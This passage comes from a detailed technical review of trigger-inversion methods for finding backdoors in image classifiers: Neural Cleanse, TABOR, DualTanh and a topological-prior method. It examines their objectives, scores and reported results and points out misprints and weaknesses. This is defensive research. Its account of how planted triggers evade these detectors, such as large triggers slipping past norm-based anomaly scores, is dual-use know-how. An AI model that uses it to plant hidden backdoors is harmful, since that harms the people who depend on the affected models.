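| ImageNet, 20 × 20 logo, bottom left | 1.000 → 0.048 | 0.135 → 0.011 | 0.239 → 0.018 |
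| ImageNet, 100 × 100 logo, bottom left | 0 → 0.951 | 0 → 0.089 | none → 0.163 |

Neural Cleanse's scores for the ten white squares all correspond to whole numbers of pixels. (In one row this is true only if the recall is 0.51 rather than the printed 0.518, but the printed F1 also fits only 0.51.) Guo and colleagues therefore probably rounded the masks to zeros and ones before scoring them, so the scores can be converted to pixel counts. For the 6 × 6 square in the first row, Neural Cleanse returned 145 pixels, of which 27 lay on the 36-pixel trigger. TABOR returned about 40, of which 35 lay on it.

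The 60 × 60 square trigger on ImageNet has 3,600 pixels. Neural Cleanse returned a mask of only about 230 pixels, 155 of them on the trigger. TABOR's mask had about 3,365 pixels, nearly all of them on the trigger.

R4 is based on the premise that restored triggers have surplus pixels, which the ImageNet masks fit even less well than the GTSRB masks do. In 17 of the ImageNet models, the Neural Cleanse mask was at most 18% as large as the true trigger, and in the other three it missed the trigger entirely. A mask can be too small and still have surplus pixels. For the 14 × 14 square in the bottom right on GTSRB, the Neural Cleanse mask included 26 pixels outside the trigger and missed 84 inside it, and trimming can correct only the 26 surplus pixels.

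It's hard to tell which part of TABOR raised recall on ImageNet. R1 and R3 generally push the mask to shrink. R4 doesn't affect the mask where the pattern is black, and the pattern should be black for the ten black squares. R2 could fill holes in a broken-up mask, but its starting weight is tiny. The cause may be a weaker penalty on mask size. TABOR lowers all six weights whenever too few images change class, and a search that ends with low weights can leave a large mask. Guo and colleagues don't report the final weights, so this is a guess.

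TABOR had a higher F1 than Neural Cleanse on 37 of the 40 models. Two of the exceptions are Firefox logos in the top right corner on GTSRB, where F1 fell from 0.556 with Neural Cleanse to 0.443 with TABOR at 8 × 8 pixels, and from 0.450 to 0.432 at 14 × 14. TABOR's precision was 1 in both cases, but it restored only about 28% of the logo. The third is the 20 × 20 logo in the bottom left on ImageNet, where Neural Cleanse found a small piece of the logo and 95% of TABOR's mask lay outside it.

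A fourth exception in the paper is a misprint. For the 40 × 40 square in the top left on ImageNet, the paper reports an F1 of 0.616 for Neural Cleanse and 0.459 for TABOR. But Neural Cleanse's precision of 0.598 and recall of 0.033 give an F1 of about 0.06, so the decimal point is probably off by one place. The error raises Neural Cleanse's average F1 on ImageNet from 0.082 to 0.110.

Logos were harder to restore than squares, perhaps because a classifier can recognize a detailed logo from part of it. TABOR's mean F1 on GTSRB was 0.77 for squares and 0.50 for logos, and on ImageNet it was 0.64 for squares and 0.21 for logos.

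### Detection in 2019 and a weak baseline

TABOR identified the correct target class in all 40 backdoored models and flagged neither of the two clean ones. In Guo and colleagues' results, Neural Cleanse identified the correct class in five of the 20 backdoored GTSRB models and two of the 20 backdoored ImageNet models. It flagged only an incorrect class in another GTSRB model, missed the remaining 32 backdoors, and wrongly flagged the clean GTSRB model.

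Neural Cleanse did much worse in Guo and colleagues' tests than in its original evaluation. Wang and colleagues had used it to detect white squares as large as 14 × 14 in the bottom right corner of GTSRB images. Guo and colleagues tested five white squares in the same corner, from 6 × 6 to 14 × 14, and their run of Neural Cleanse missed all five.

The 145-pixel mask for the 6 × 6 square is especially odd. The true trigger has 36 pixels and sends nearly every image to the target class, so a search for the smallest working mask should not end at four times that size. The optimizer may have got stuck, the size penalty may have been too weak, or rounding may have turned many faint pixels into full ones. Part of the gap between the methods could therefore come from this particular run of Neural Cleanse, which is one reason to give more weight to later comparisons by other groups.

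The tests on deeper networks add to the doubt. Guo and colleagues put an 8 × 8 square in a deeper GTSRB model and a 40 × 40 logo in an ImageNet model with the ResNet architecture. They concluded that network complexity makes no difference, because TABOR and Neural Cleanse found the right class in both models. But Neural Cleanse had missed the same two triggers in the shallower networks, so its results improved on the more complex models.

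Neural Cleanse did not detect backdoors better when it restored triggers more faithfully. On GTSRB, its mean F1 was 0.38 in the five models where it named the right class and 0.46 in the fourteen where it missed the backdoor. This is because its anomaly index flags a class for having a small mask. The four GTSRB models with the smallest restored masks relative to the true trigger were all among its five successes. A faithful restoration of a large trigger has a large norm, so the index is less likely to flag it. TABOR's mask for the 60 × 60 square has roughly fifteen times the norm of the Neural Cleanse mask, so the index might well have failed to flag it.

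Guo and colleagues also tested two backdoors in the same model. When the backdoors had different target classes, TABOR found both on each dataset and flagged nothing else. On ImageNet, Neural Cleanse flagged only wrong classes. The paper is inconsistent about Neural Cleanse's result on GTSRB, describing it as a miss in one place and as a detection with false positives in another.

When both backdoors had the same target class, each method restored only one trigger. Guo and colleagues then patched the models with that trigger and searched again. TABOR found the second trigger on GTSRB but not on ImageNet, and Neural Cleanse found it on neither dataset.

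### The 2019 score

The outlier test of TABOR-2019 still uses the median and the MAD, but it replaces the mask norm with a score that draws on all four penalties. Let d be the side of the image in pixels, and let F be a map with a 1 wherever M ⊙ Δ is above zero and a 0 elsewhere. The score is

A = log(‖F‖₁ / d²) + log(s(F) / (d(d − 1))) − log a₁ − log a₂ − log a₃

Here ‖F‖₁ is the number of pixels in the trigger and s(F) is the length of its outline, as in R2. Running the model gives the attack success rate a₁, the accuracy a₂ on images with the trigger area cut out (corresponding to R3), and the accuracy a₃ when the model receives only the important features of the stamped image (corresponding to R4). A planted trigger should be small, compact and effective, so a low score is suspicious.

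Size and outline dominate the sum. A solid 8 × 8 square away from the border has 64 pixels and an outline of 32. If the same 64 pixels are isolated from one another, the outline is 256, which raises the score by log 8, or about 2.1. Doubling the side of the square also raises it by 2.1, because the area grows fourfold and the outline twofold. A drop in attack success from 99% to 50% adds only 0.7. (The divisors d² and d(d − 1) have no influence on detection, because they shift the score of every class by the same amount.)

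The definition of F excludes black triggers, and half of the ImageNet triggers were black squares. If Δ is zero on a black square, M ⊙ Δ is also zero there, and the square does not appear in F. Subtracting an average colour from the image makes black negative, which is still not above zero. A perfectly restored black square therefore has an empty F, so its score contains the logarithm of zero.

The same problem arises with patterns that cover the whole image. They have no outline, so s(F) is zero and the score tends to minus infinity, the most suspicious value possible. If TABOR computes its mask with Neural Cleanse's tanh formula, no mask value is exactly zero, so any pattern without black pixels counts as covering the whole image. Guo and colleagues must have dealt with such cases somehow, perhaps by cutting off small values, but the paper gives no rule.

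### The 2020 revision

Guo and colleagues published the revised method at ICDM, a data-mining conference, in November 2020. The abstract reports 112 networks on five datasets. They now list only two kinds of bad trigger, those that are too large and those that cover the true trigger plus extra pixels. They removed scattered triggers and triggers that hide the key object from the list, and dropped R2 and R3, the penalties against them, from the objective. They give no reason for dropping either penalty. In the discussion, they still describe the objective as built on the idea that a planted trigger does not block key objects, although no remaining term tests for that.

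R1 stays as the only penalty. R4 gives way to a pruning step, which Guo and colleagues run after the search has produced a mask M and a pattern Δ. They keep both fixed, stamp the trigger on clean images to get x′, and look for a second mask M̂ that minimizes

average of ℓ(f(x′ ⊙ M̂), y) + λ · E(M̂)

E is the elastic net from R1. M̂ blanks out as much of the stamped images as possible while the model still assigns them to the tested class y. The final restored trigger is M̂ ⊙ Δ.

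This fixes the main defect of R4. M̂ is separate from the trigger mask and has its own size penalty, so a surplus pixel now increases the penalty with no offsetting benefit. All the images also share one M̂, which keeps the step fairly fast.

Two problems remain. The formula does not confine M̂ to the area of M, so M̂ can also keep parts of the clean images if they help. Pruning also cannot recover pixels that the search left out, and missing pixels were the main problem with Neural Cleanse's masks on ImageNet.

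Colour also matters. If blanked pixels are black, the model receives the same input whether or not M̂ keeps a black trigger, so the size penalty will delete the trigger from M̂. The method reportedly succeeded on the black squares, so blanked pixels may have been grey for the ImageNet networks.

### A score based on what pruning removes

The five parts of the old score shrink to two:

A = log((‖M‖₁ − ‖M̂‖₁) / d²) − log(attack success rate)

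The difference in norms is the mask area lost in pruning. Guo and colleagues expect a planted trigger to lose little area and succeed on nearly all images. They expect natural triggers to lose more and succeed less often, so a low score is again suspicious.

If pruning removes nothing, the difference is zero and its logarithm is undefined. A flawless restoration, the best possible outcome of the search, therefore has no score. The logarithm is also undefined if M̂ has a larger norm than M, because the difference is then negative. This can happen when M contains many values near 0.5 and M̂ keeps those pixels at full strength. Adding a small constant to the difference would avoid the first case, but the paper does not mention one.

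Scores close to this limit are also unstable. Losing ten pixels instead of one raises the score by 2.3, as does losing a hundred instead of ten, while a drop in attack success from 99% to 90% adds only about 0.1. The outcome can therefore depend on whether a few pixels are pruned, which depends on λ and on when the optimizer stops.

The new score no longer measures size on its own. A natural trigger of 500 pixels that loses two to pruning looks more suspicious than a planted one of 64 pixels that loses four. This helps detect large planted triggers, which Neural Cleanse misses because their norm is high. But it fits awkwardly with the reason for pruning. Guo and colleagues prune because the trigger for the true target class has surplus pixels, yet they then rely on that trigger losing fewer pixels than the others.

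### How much the score contributed

The 2020 experiments include a comparison that partly separates the score from the objective. Guo and colleagues trained twenty models with BadNets backdoors on each of five datasets and scanned them in three ways:

- Neural Cleanse, with its own triggers and its own score
- NC++, which applies TABOR's score to the triggers that Neural Cleanse restored
- TABOR, with its own triggers and score

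The table gives the mean F1 of the restored triggers and the number of models, out of twenty, in which each scan identified the infected class.

| Dataset | F1, Neural Cleanse | F1, TABOR | Right class, Neural Cleanse | Right class, NC++ | Right class, TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.584 | 0.680 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| GTSRB | 0.447 | 0.638 | 5 | 11 | 20 |
| ImageNet | 0.110 | 0.424 | 2 | 15 | 20 |
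| LFW | 0.186 | 0.259 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| YouTube Face | 0.172 | 0.272 | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| All | | | 54 | 82 | 100 |

Applying TABOR's score to the same triggers raises the total from 54 to 82, and using TABOR's own triggers adds another 18. On ImageNet, Neural Cleanse restored almost nothing of the true triggers, but the new score still increased its successes from two to fifteen. Fragments of a trigger are therefore evidently enough for detection with a suitable score.

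The scans also flagged classes without a backdoor. TABOR did so in 11 of the 100 models, five on GTSRB, four on ImageNet and two on YouTube Face. NC++ flagged a wrong class alongside the right one in one model. Neural Cleanse did so in 16 and flagged only wrong classes in three more. If a scan succeeds only when it flags the infected class and no other, Neural Cleanse succeeds on 38 models, NC++ on 81 and TABOR on 89. The new score accounts for 43 of TABOR's 51 additional successes over Neural Cleanse, and the new triggers account for eight.

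Guo and colleagues regard the extra classes as harmless, because the user can patch them along with the real one in fewer than ten rounds of training. That is reasonable once the user knows the model has a backdoor, but in a clean model, flagging even one class is a false alarm. NC++ and TABOR passed all five clean models, one per dataset, but five are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A method that wrongly flagged 45% of clean models would still pass five in a row about one time in twenty. TABOR flagged a class with no backdoor in a quarter of the backdoored GTSRB models, so it could plausibly flag some clean GTSRB models too.

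The rise from 54 to 82 with NC++ is also a joint effect, of pruning and scoring. The score requires M̂, so Guo and colleagues must have pruned Neural Cleanse's triggers too. They left out the fourth combination, TABOR's triggers scored by the old mask norm. If that had done badly, which seems likely for large triggers, the better triggers would be useful only with the new score.

The 2020 fidelity means for GTSRB and ImageNet are the averages of the forty rows published in 2019, for both methods. The Neural Cleanse mean of 0.110 on ImageNet includes the misprinted 0.616. But TABOR had changed in the meantime, from four penalties to one penalty and a pruning step. The revised search is very unlikely to have reproduced both TABOR averages by chance, so the two 2020 rows probably describe the triggers of TABOR-2019. Neural Cleanse's detection counts on the two datasets are also the same as in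 2019.

This leaves MNIST, LFW and YouTube Face as the only new evidence on the revised method's fidelity. The method's F1 is higher than Neural Cleanse's on all three, but the gains are between 0.07 and 0.10, compared with 0.19 on GTSRB and 0.31 on ImageNet.

### Patching

Guo and colleagues also repaired the models by retraining them on correctly labelled images stamped with the restored triggers, as Wang and colleagues had done. They then measured how often the true trigger still worked, averaging over the twenty models for each dataset.

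| Dataset | Attack success before | After, Neural Cleanse | After, NC++ | After, TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 30.3% | 18.7% | 11.2% |
| GTSRB | 99.9% | 75.5% | 45.8% | 1.5% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 89.6% | 39.2% | 5.8% |
| LFW | 96.0% | 47.5% | 16.2% | 8.6% |
| YouTube Face | 99.4% | 36.0% | 23.0% | 4.8% |

Average attack success after patching was lowest with TABOR on every dataset, and Guo and colleagues credit both its better detection and its better triggers. On GTSRB, most of the improvement came from detection. Neural Cleanse missed the infected class in 15 of the 20 models (75%), and average attack success after patching was 75.5%. NC++ missed it in nine (45%), and the average was 45.8%. If the missed models kept their backdoors at full strength, attack success in the remaining models was about 2% with either method, compared with 1.5% for TABOR. A trigger with an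 F1 around 0.45 was apparently good enough to remove the backdoor.

The same calculation gives about 13% for Neural Cleanse and 14% for NC++ on MNIST, not far above TABOR's 11.2%. (Part of this remainder may not be a working backdoor at all. About a tenth of MNIST images already belong to any given target class, and a correct answer on those may count as a successful attack.)

On ImageNet and YouTube Face, better triggers seem to help. In the models where NC++ found the infected class, attack success after patching works out to about 19% and 15%, compared with TABOR's 5.8% and 4.8%. LFW is harder to interpret because NC++ found the infected class in only three more models than Neural Cleanse, and repairing those perfectly could not by itself lower the average from 47.5% to 16.2%. NC++ may have patched the models with pruned triggers, but the paper does not specify which version it used.

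Guo and colleagues also report that patched models classify ordinary images at least as well as before. The accuracy they tabulate does not support this, because they define it as the share of images with the trigger that the model assigns to their original class, which is another measure of how well patching removed the backdoor.

TABOR takes two to three times as long as Neural Cleanse to restore triggers because its objective is longer and it adds pruning. Guo and colleagues put the extra time at no more than a couple of hours for the networks they tested.

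### The missing ablation

Neither version of the paper includes an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method at a time and measures what changes. In 2020, Guo and colleagues leave a "fine-grained ablation study" of the individual penalties to future work. The 2020 paper also does not directly compare the old objective with the new one.

Without such an experiment, one can't tell whether R2 reduced scattered triggers or whether R3 kept masks away from key objects. Guo and colleagues may have dropped both terms to save computation or to make the method easier to tune, so the removal isn't evidence that the terms were useless. However, the published results give no reason to copy them.

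The contribution of R1 is just as uncertain. NC++ and TABOR-2020 nominally differ only in their search objective. The revised objective differs from that of Neural Cleanse mainly in two small additions, the L2 norm of the mask and a penalty on the part of the pattern that the mask hides. Neither addition makes masks sparser, and together they seem unlikely to explain the 18 additional infected classes found.

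Differences in how the two methods adjust their weights could have mattered more. The choice of triggers could have too, because 14 of the 18 are on GTSRB and ImageNet, where the fidelity figures appear to come from the older objective with all four penalties. If those triggers were also used in the 2020 detection test, some of the gain came from penalties that the revised method no longer contains.

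## Near-binary masks and inversion without a mask (2019 to 2022)

A planted patch completely replaces the pixels beneath it, so its mask contains only zeros and ones. Neither Neural Cleanse's size penalty nor TABOR's penalties push mask values to those extremes, and TABOR's smoothness penalty even favours faint masks. A defender can round the mask afterwards or search for the trigger without a mask.

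*AEVA* (2021), a method for detecting backdoors without access to the model's weights, defines the mask as binary but notes that a trigger spread over much of the image needs low, fractional mask values to go unnoticed. Rounding the mask therefore suits patches but would destroy a faint trigger that covers the whole image.

Wang and colleagues also had solid patches in mind. They describe trigger size as the number of pixels the trigger replaces, but they compute the mask's L1 norm, which equals that number only if every mask value is zero or one.

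### Why the mask stays fractional

Neural Cleanse uses a tanh to keep its mask values between 0 and 1, but the tanh doesn't drive them to either end and, if anything, slows them down near the ends. The mask value m changes with the underlying variable θ at a rate of 2m(1 − m), which is 0.5 when m is 0.5 but about 0.02 when m is 0.01. In plain gradient descent, the same gradient with respect to m therefore moves θ only 4% as far when m is 0.01 as when it is 0.5. Adam, the optimizer in Neural Cleanse, rescales its steps and offsets much of this, but θ would still have to go to minus infinity for m to reach zero.

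The faint pixels may also help the trigger work. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Guanhong Tao, Guangyu Shen and colleagues examined this by running Neural Cleanse ten times on a clean classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. They were looking for a natural trigger that makes the classifier label planes as dogs. A large share of the mask values lay between 0 and 0.1, so those pixels kept at least 90% of their original value. The trigger changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels and worked on 66% of the test images.

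They then set the smallest mask values to zero, a few at a time. Success began to fall quickly once about 150 pixels were left, after almost four fifths of the changed pixels had been removed. Many of the faint pixels were therefore unnecessary, but a good number were needed.

In a broader test on clean models, they cut each Neural Cleanse trigger down to the number of pixels that their own method needed. Each trigger had to make the model classify images from one class as one other class.

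| Test | Success before cutting | Success after cutting |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average over all class pairs | 65.5% | 39.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers), average over all class pairs | 76.6% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet, sea turtle to kangaroo | 28% | 22% |

The cut caused almost no loss on SVHN. Tao, Shen and colleagues attribute this to digits being so simple that a few pixels can form something like a 1. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, planes to horses, 7.3% remained.

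Unlike cutting, rounding also raises the surviving pixels to full strength. A pixel at 0.6 would become solid, which could restore some of the lost success, so the CIFAR-10 figures may overstate the damage from rounding.

### Size limits and thresholds

ABS, a scanner from 2019, looks for individual neurons that can push a model towards one class, then reconstructs a trigger from them. Its mask is nominally binary, but the search adjusts it by gradient descent, so values between zero and one can appear. The size penalty becomes much heavier once the sum of the mask's values exceeds a set limit, which restrains the sum but doesn't make the individual values binary.

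Rounding a fractional mask requires a threshold, and the result depends heavily on its value. For example, if a mask has 100 pixels at 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 deletes all of them, while a threshold of 0.05 sets them all to 1 and raises the L1 norm from 10 to 100. In a scan that compares trigger sizes, the choice of threshold could decide which class looks suspicious.

Tao, Shen and colleagues compared their method with ABS on one pair of classes, planes and cars, in a clean CIFAR-10 model. The ABS trigger had 84 pixels and worked on 38% of the test images, while theirs had 38 pixels and worked on 78%. When they cut the ABS trigger to 38 pixels, its success rate fell to 16%. This is only one pair, but it suggests that limiting the mask size doesn't make up for a poor search.

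### The trouble with a product

Tao, Shen and colleagues attribute the poor search to the multiplication of mask and pattern. The optimizer has to adjust both at once, and the value of each changes the effect of the other. They argue that this creates local optima, where the search stops before it reaches a small trigger that works.

The stamping formula shows how this can happen. For one pixel, x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ. A small change in the colour Δ changes the stamped pixel by m times as much, which is very little when the mask is faint. A small change in the mask value m changes it by Δ − x times as much, which is very little when the colour is close to that of the image.

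Suppose the backdoor reacts to a white pixel (value 1) where the clean images average 0.45, and the search starts with a colour of 0.5. Raising the mask value then brightens the pixel by only 0.05 per unit on average, compared with 0.55 if the colour were already white. This barely lowers the classification loss, so the size penalty may shrink the mask value to, say, 0.02. The gradient for the colour is then only 2% of what it would be under a full mask, so the pixel is unlikely to turn white and the search will likely miss this part of the true trigger because of the starting colour.

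As evidence, Tao, Shen and colleagues plot the loss around an optimum along two random directions. The surface for Neural Cleanse has several dips, while the surface for their method descends smoothly. Two directions can't reveal much about a search over thousands of variables, so the plot illustrates the claim more than it proves it. *Pick your Poison* (2023), a study of data-poisoning attacks, also lists local minima as a reason Neural Cleanse misses patch backdoors, citing earlier work.

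### A positive and a negative change

The alternative is to drop the mask and search directly for the change to each pixel. Tao, Shen and colleagues published their code under the name PixelBackdoor, and *BEAGLE* (2023), a study of how to reconstruct attacks after the fact, lists a method called DualTanh, the name used here. Each colour channel of each pixel gets two variables, b₊ for brightening and b₋ for darkening:

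x′ = clip(x + 255 · u(b₊) − 255 · u(b₋)), with u(b) = ½(tanh b + 1)

Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and clip limits values to that range. The function u rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends.

A grey pixel with a value of 100 stays at 100 when b₊ and b₋ are both −3, because u is about 0.0025 for each and the formula adds and subtracts the same 0.6. If b₊ rises to 3, u(b₊) becomes 0.9975 and the formula adds 254.4. The sum is about 354, which clip reduces to 255, so the pixel turns white. If b₋ rises to 3 instead, the pixel turns black.

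With two variables, an unused pixel can stay unused while the optimizer works on others, because moving b₊ from −3 to −2.9 changes the pixel by only about 0.14 of a level. A single variable could also cover both directions, with a change of 255 · tanh(b), but zero change would then lie at b = 0, where tanh is steepest, and moving b from 0 to 0.1 would change the pixel by 25 levels.

This formula adds to the image's pixel values, whereas a sticker replaces them. For a white or black sticker the result is the same, because a full change in either direction takes any pixel to the end of the scale. No single change can produce a mid-grey sticker, because to reach 128, a pixel at 50 has to gain 78 and a pixel at 200 has to lose 72. DualTanh can only approximate such a trigger, for instance with a pattern of light and dark pixels that has a similar effect on the network.

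### Approximating the number of changed pixels

The natural measure of size for a solid patch is the L0 norm, the number of pixels that differ from the original. Gradient descent can't minimize it directly, because the count is flat almost everywhere and jumps when a pixel first changes. DualTanh uses a smooth penalty instead:

α · Σ [max u(b₊ / 10) + max u(b₋ / 10)]

The sum runs over all pixels, and each maximum is over the three colour channels. The search adjusts the weight α according to the attack success rate, much as Neural Cleanse adjusts λ.

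Dividing by 10 stretches the curve, which makes the penalty behave more like a count. Eliminating b from the two formulas gives the penalty for a change c, measured as a share of the full range:

c^0.1 / (c^0.1 + (1 − c)^0.1)

The table compares this with a penalty proportional to the change, as in an L1 norm, and with the true count.

| Change c | Proportional penalty | DualTanh penalty | Count |
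|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1 |

The penalty for a 1% change is nearly two thirds of the penalty for an almost complete one. A hundred pixels at 0.1 therefore have a total penalty of about 45, while ten pixels at 0.99 have a total of about 6. This favors solid patches, unlike the L1 norm, which is proportional to the change and gives a total of about 10 in both cases.

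The approximation develops gradually during the search. In the example above, the unchanged grey pixel has both variables at −3 and still adds 0.71 to the penalty, while the white one adds 1.00. The penalty keeps pulling unused variables down, and at −20 each variable adds only 0.02. The total is then roughly proportional to the number of changed pixels.

The penalty also depends on colour, unlike a count of changed pixels. Turning a grey pixel white requires only brightening, so the pixel counts once. Turning it yellow requires brightening red and green and darkening blue, so it counts twice. A yellow trigger therefore has about twice the penalty of a white one of the same area.

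### A faster version that can freeze

Tao, Shen and colleagues also describe a simpler formula for the stamped image:

x′ = clip(x + clip(255 · b₊) − clip(255 · b₋))

Here a variable at or below 0 has no effect, and a variable at or above 1 has the full effect. The penalty still uses tanh. The search runs faster because the classification loss stops adjusting pixels whose variables have reached 0 or 1.

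But a pixel that drops out can't come back, even if it would later improve the trigger. If b₊ falls to −0.1, small changes to it don't affect the image, so the classification loss has zero slope there. The penalty's slope is still about 0.05α, which pushes b₊ further down. With the tanh formula, the slope at −3 is about 1% of its maximum, so the pixel can still recover.

Tao, Shen and colleagues found that the simpler formula worked just as well for natural triggers in clean models, but that planted triggers required the tanh formula. They speculate that backdoored models are more non-linear and need a smoother loss. Freezing could be another reason, because a search that drops part of the planted patch early can't recover that part, while in a clean model, many other sets of pixels may work. They report no experiment that would distinguish the two explanations.

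### Variables or penalty

The ablation separates the effect of the new variables from that of the new penalty, at least for one natural trigger. It consists of ten searches per setting for a trigger that makes the classifier label planes as dogs.

| Setting | Changed pixels | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 38.7 | 80.1% |
| Without the tanh penalty | 46.4 | 79.7% |
| One variable, brightening only | 84.5 | 72.6% |
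| One variable for both directions | 1,024 | 91.0% |
| One variable for both directions, without the tanh penalty | 1,023.1 | 88.4% |

Most of the reduction in changed pixels comes from the choice of variables. With one variable for both brightening and darkening, the search changes every pixel in the image, whichever penalty it uses. The brighten-only setting still has a range of variable values that produce no change, and it reduces the count to 84.5 pixels. Allowing darkening too roughly halves that number, and the tanh penalty removes about eight more pixels.

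The small effect of the penalty is less surprising if Tao, Shen and colleagues ran this test with the simpler formula, which they recommend for natural triggers. In that formula, a pixel goes from no change to full change as b rises from 0 to 1, and the penalty rises almost linearly over that range, from 0.50 to 0.55. It then treats partial changes much as an L1 norm does, and the flat stretch below zero has to keep the trigger small. They don't specify which formula they used here or what replaced the tanh penalty when they removed it. They also didn't run an ablation on detection accuracy.

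### Smaller natural triggers

Their comparison with Neural Cleanse is mostly about natural triggers in clean models. They gave each method 100 images on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet, and aimed for 90% success on those images instead of the original 99%. They then measured success on images the search had not used.

On CIFAR-10, DualTanh triggers worked on 78.2% of new images on average, compared with 65.5% for Neural Cleanse, and changed about a tenth as many pixels. The ImageNet results below are averages over eight pairs of classes.

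| | Neural Cleanse | DualTanh |
|---|---|---|
| Changed pixels | 26,473 | 578 |
| Attack success on new images | 42.3% | 62.3% |
| Minutes per trigger | 9.2 | 4.3 |

The sizes differ by a factor of 46, though Tao, Shen and colleagues describe the difference as two orders of magnitude. Two further baselines, adapted from methods for fooling a classifier with small image changes, did much worse. One took 14 to 18 hours per trigger and never exceeded 4% success, and the other changed nearly every pixel and reached at most 14%.

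Counting changed pixels favours the method designed to minimize that count. A separate experiment on six clean models allows a fairer comparison. Both methods ran until 90% of the images changed class. The average mask norm for Neural Cleanse was between 53 and 72, depending on the model, while DualTanh changed between 33 and 44 pixels. A solid mask's L1 norm equals its pixel count, so the DualTanh triggers would have scored better even on that norm, although the conversion is approximate because some of the counted pixels may have changed only in part. Neural Cleanse apparently failed to find solutions that score better on its own objective. This is better evidence for the local-optimum argument than the plot of the loss surface.

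However, smaller triggers improve detection only if the target class's trigger shrinks proportionally more than the rest. If a better search halves the trigger size for every class, the median and the MAD also halve, and each class keeps the same anomaly index.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), point out that Neural Cleanse in effect looks for the smallest adversarial patch, a patch that fools a classifier whether or not anyone planted a backdoor. Tao, Wang and colleagues, in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), found such a patch for a normally trained ImageNet model. It measures about 22 × 22 pixels, under 1% of the image, and sends 93.8% of the validation images to a single class. The planted trigger they compare it with covers 4.6% of the image.

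### Detection with the new objective

The most direct test of detection used models from TrojAI, the US government programme. Tao, Shen and colleagues took 100 models from each of rounds 2, 3 and 4, half of them clean, and scanned them with K-Arm, which focuses mostly on the most promising classes. They replaced K-Arm's usual Neural Cleanse optimization with DualTanh and changed nothing else. Their table also includes results for ABS and TABOR, copied from the K-Arm paper.

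| Scanner | Accuracy, round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Arm with Neural Cleanse | 85% | 91% | 87% | 183 to 292 |
| K-Arm with DualTanh | 85% | 92% | 89% | 198 to 320 |
| ABS | 62% | 71% | 79% | 525 to 1,527 |
| TABOR | 55% | 60% | 60% | over 30,000 |

With 100 models per round, the improvement is three more correct verdicts out of 300. A difference this small could easily be chance, although Tao, Shen and colleagues call a gain of two percentage points non-trivial because K-Arm was already close to 90%. DualTanh also lost its speed advantage here, taking 8% to 10% longer than Neural Cleanse, perhaps because planted triggers need the slower tanh formula.

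TABOR did only slightly better than chance and took more than eight hours per model, although it had a perfect record in Guo and colleagues' own experiments. The comparison with K-Arm doesn't isolate the effect of TABOR's objective, because K-Arm also uses a different method to choose which classes to search.

Evidence on trigger fidelity is limited. Tao, Shen and colleagues show two restored TrojAI triggers. Neural Cleanse changed 381 pixels for one and 616 for the other, while DualTanh changed 86 and 351. They treat the smaller triggers as better and do not report precision, recall or F1. A smaller trigger may have fewer stray pixels, but it may also cover less of the true trigger. On the large ImageNet triggers in Guo and colleagues' tests, Neural Cleanse already recovered too little of the patch, and a penalty on the number of pixels does not push the search toward recovering more.

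DualTanh's clearest gains over Neural Cleanse were on backdoors that aren't patches. WaNet, for example, uses a slight warping of the whole image as its trigger. On four published WaNet models, Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74, all below the threshold of 2, while DualTanh gave indices between 2.25 and 3.15. Tao, Shen and colleagues inspected the models and found that the models had learned simple features, such as curly lines, which a small trigger can imitate. DualTanh therefore detected the backdoor by finding a different pattern that activates it, without recovering the warp.

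DualTanh also flagged a CIFAR-10 model with a faint trigger spread over the whole image, with an index of 2.28 compared with 0.77 for Neural Cleanse. Its indices were 3.04 and 3.37 on two MNIST models trained to evade trigger inversion. These seven models all had backdoors, and Tao, Shen and colleagues give no indices for clean counterparts, so the results don't show how often DualTanh would falsely flag them.

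## Connected masks and several candidate triggers (2021 to 2022)

DualTanh's penalty depends on how many pixels change, regardless of where they are, so scattered specks get the same penalty as a solid patch of the same area. Scattering was common in practice. *Detection of Trojan Attacks to Deep Neural Networks*, a set of lecture slides by Chen (2021), notes that reconstructed triggers are scattered even when the model has a backdoor. *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which Chen co-wrote, adds two losses to the search. The topological loss penalizes every separate region of the mask except the most prominent one. The diversity loss makes repeated searches return different triggers, so that the scan doesn't depend on a single attempt. The TrojAI final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls the method TopoTrigger.

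### One blob or two

TABOR's smoothness penalty can be the same for one connected region as for two separate ones. For example, one mask might be a solid 2 × 2 block with a straight tail of four pixels attached, and another might be two separate 2 × 2 blocks. Both have eight pixels at full strength and an outline of 16 pixel sides, so their L1 norm, L2 norm and smoothness penalty are identical. Moving the two blocks to opposite ends of the image changes none of these values.

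Two pixels belong to the same region if a path of masked pixels joins them, and the path may be long. Fractional masks add another difficulty, because the number of regions depends on the minimum mask value at which a pixel counts as masked.

### Lowering a threshold through the mask

Persistent homology, a technique from computational topology, deals with this by using every threshold in turn. Consider a mask with only one row of seven pixels:

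0.1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6, 0.3, 0

Start with a threshold of 1 and lower it, keeping the pixels at or above it.

| Threshold | Pixels kept | Separate regions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2nd | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2nd; 5th | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2nd and 3rd; 5th | 2 |
| 0.3 | 2nd and 3rd; 5th and 6th | 2 |
| 0.2 | 2nd to 6th | 1 |

A region's birth is the threshold at which it appears. When two regions merge, the one with the lower peak ends, and the threshold at which they merge is its death. The region around the fifth pixel has a birth of 0.6 and a death of 0.2. The region around the second pixel has a birth of 0.9 and never merges into a higher one. The gap between birth and death, called persistence, measures how far a peak stands out from its surroundings.

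Hu and colleagues leave out the most persistent region and penalize the rest:

L_topo = Σ (birth − death)²

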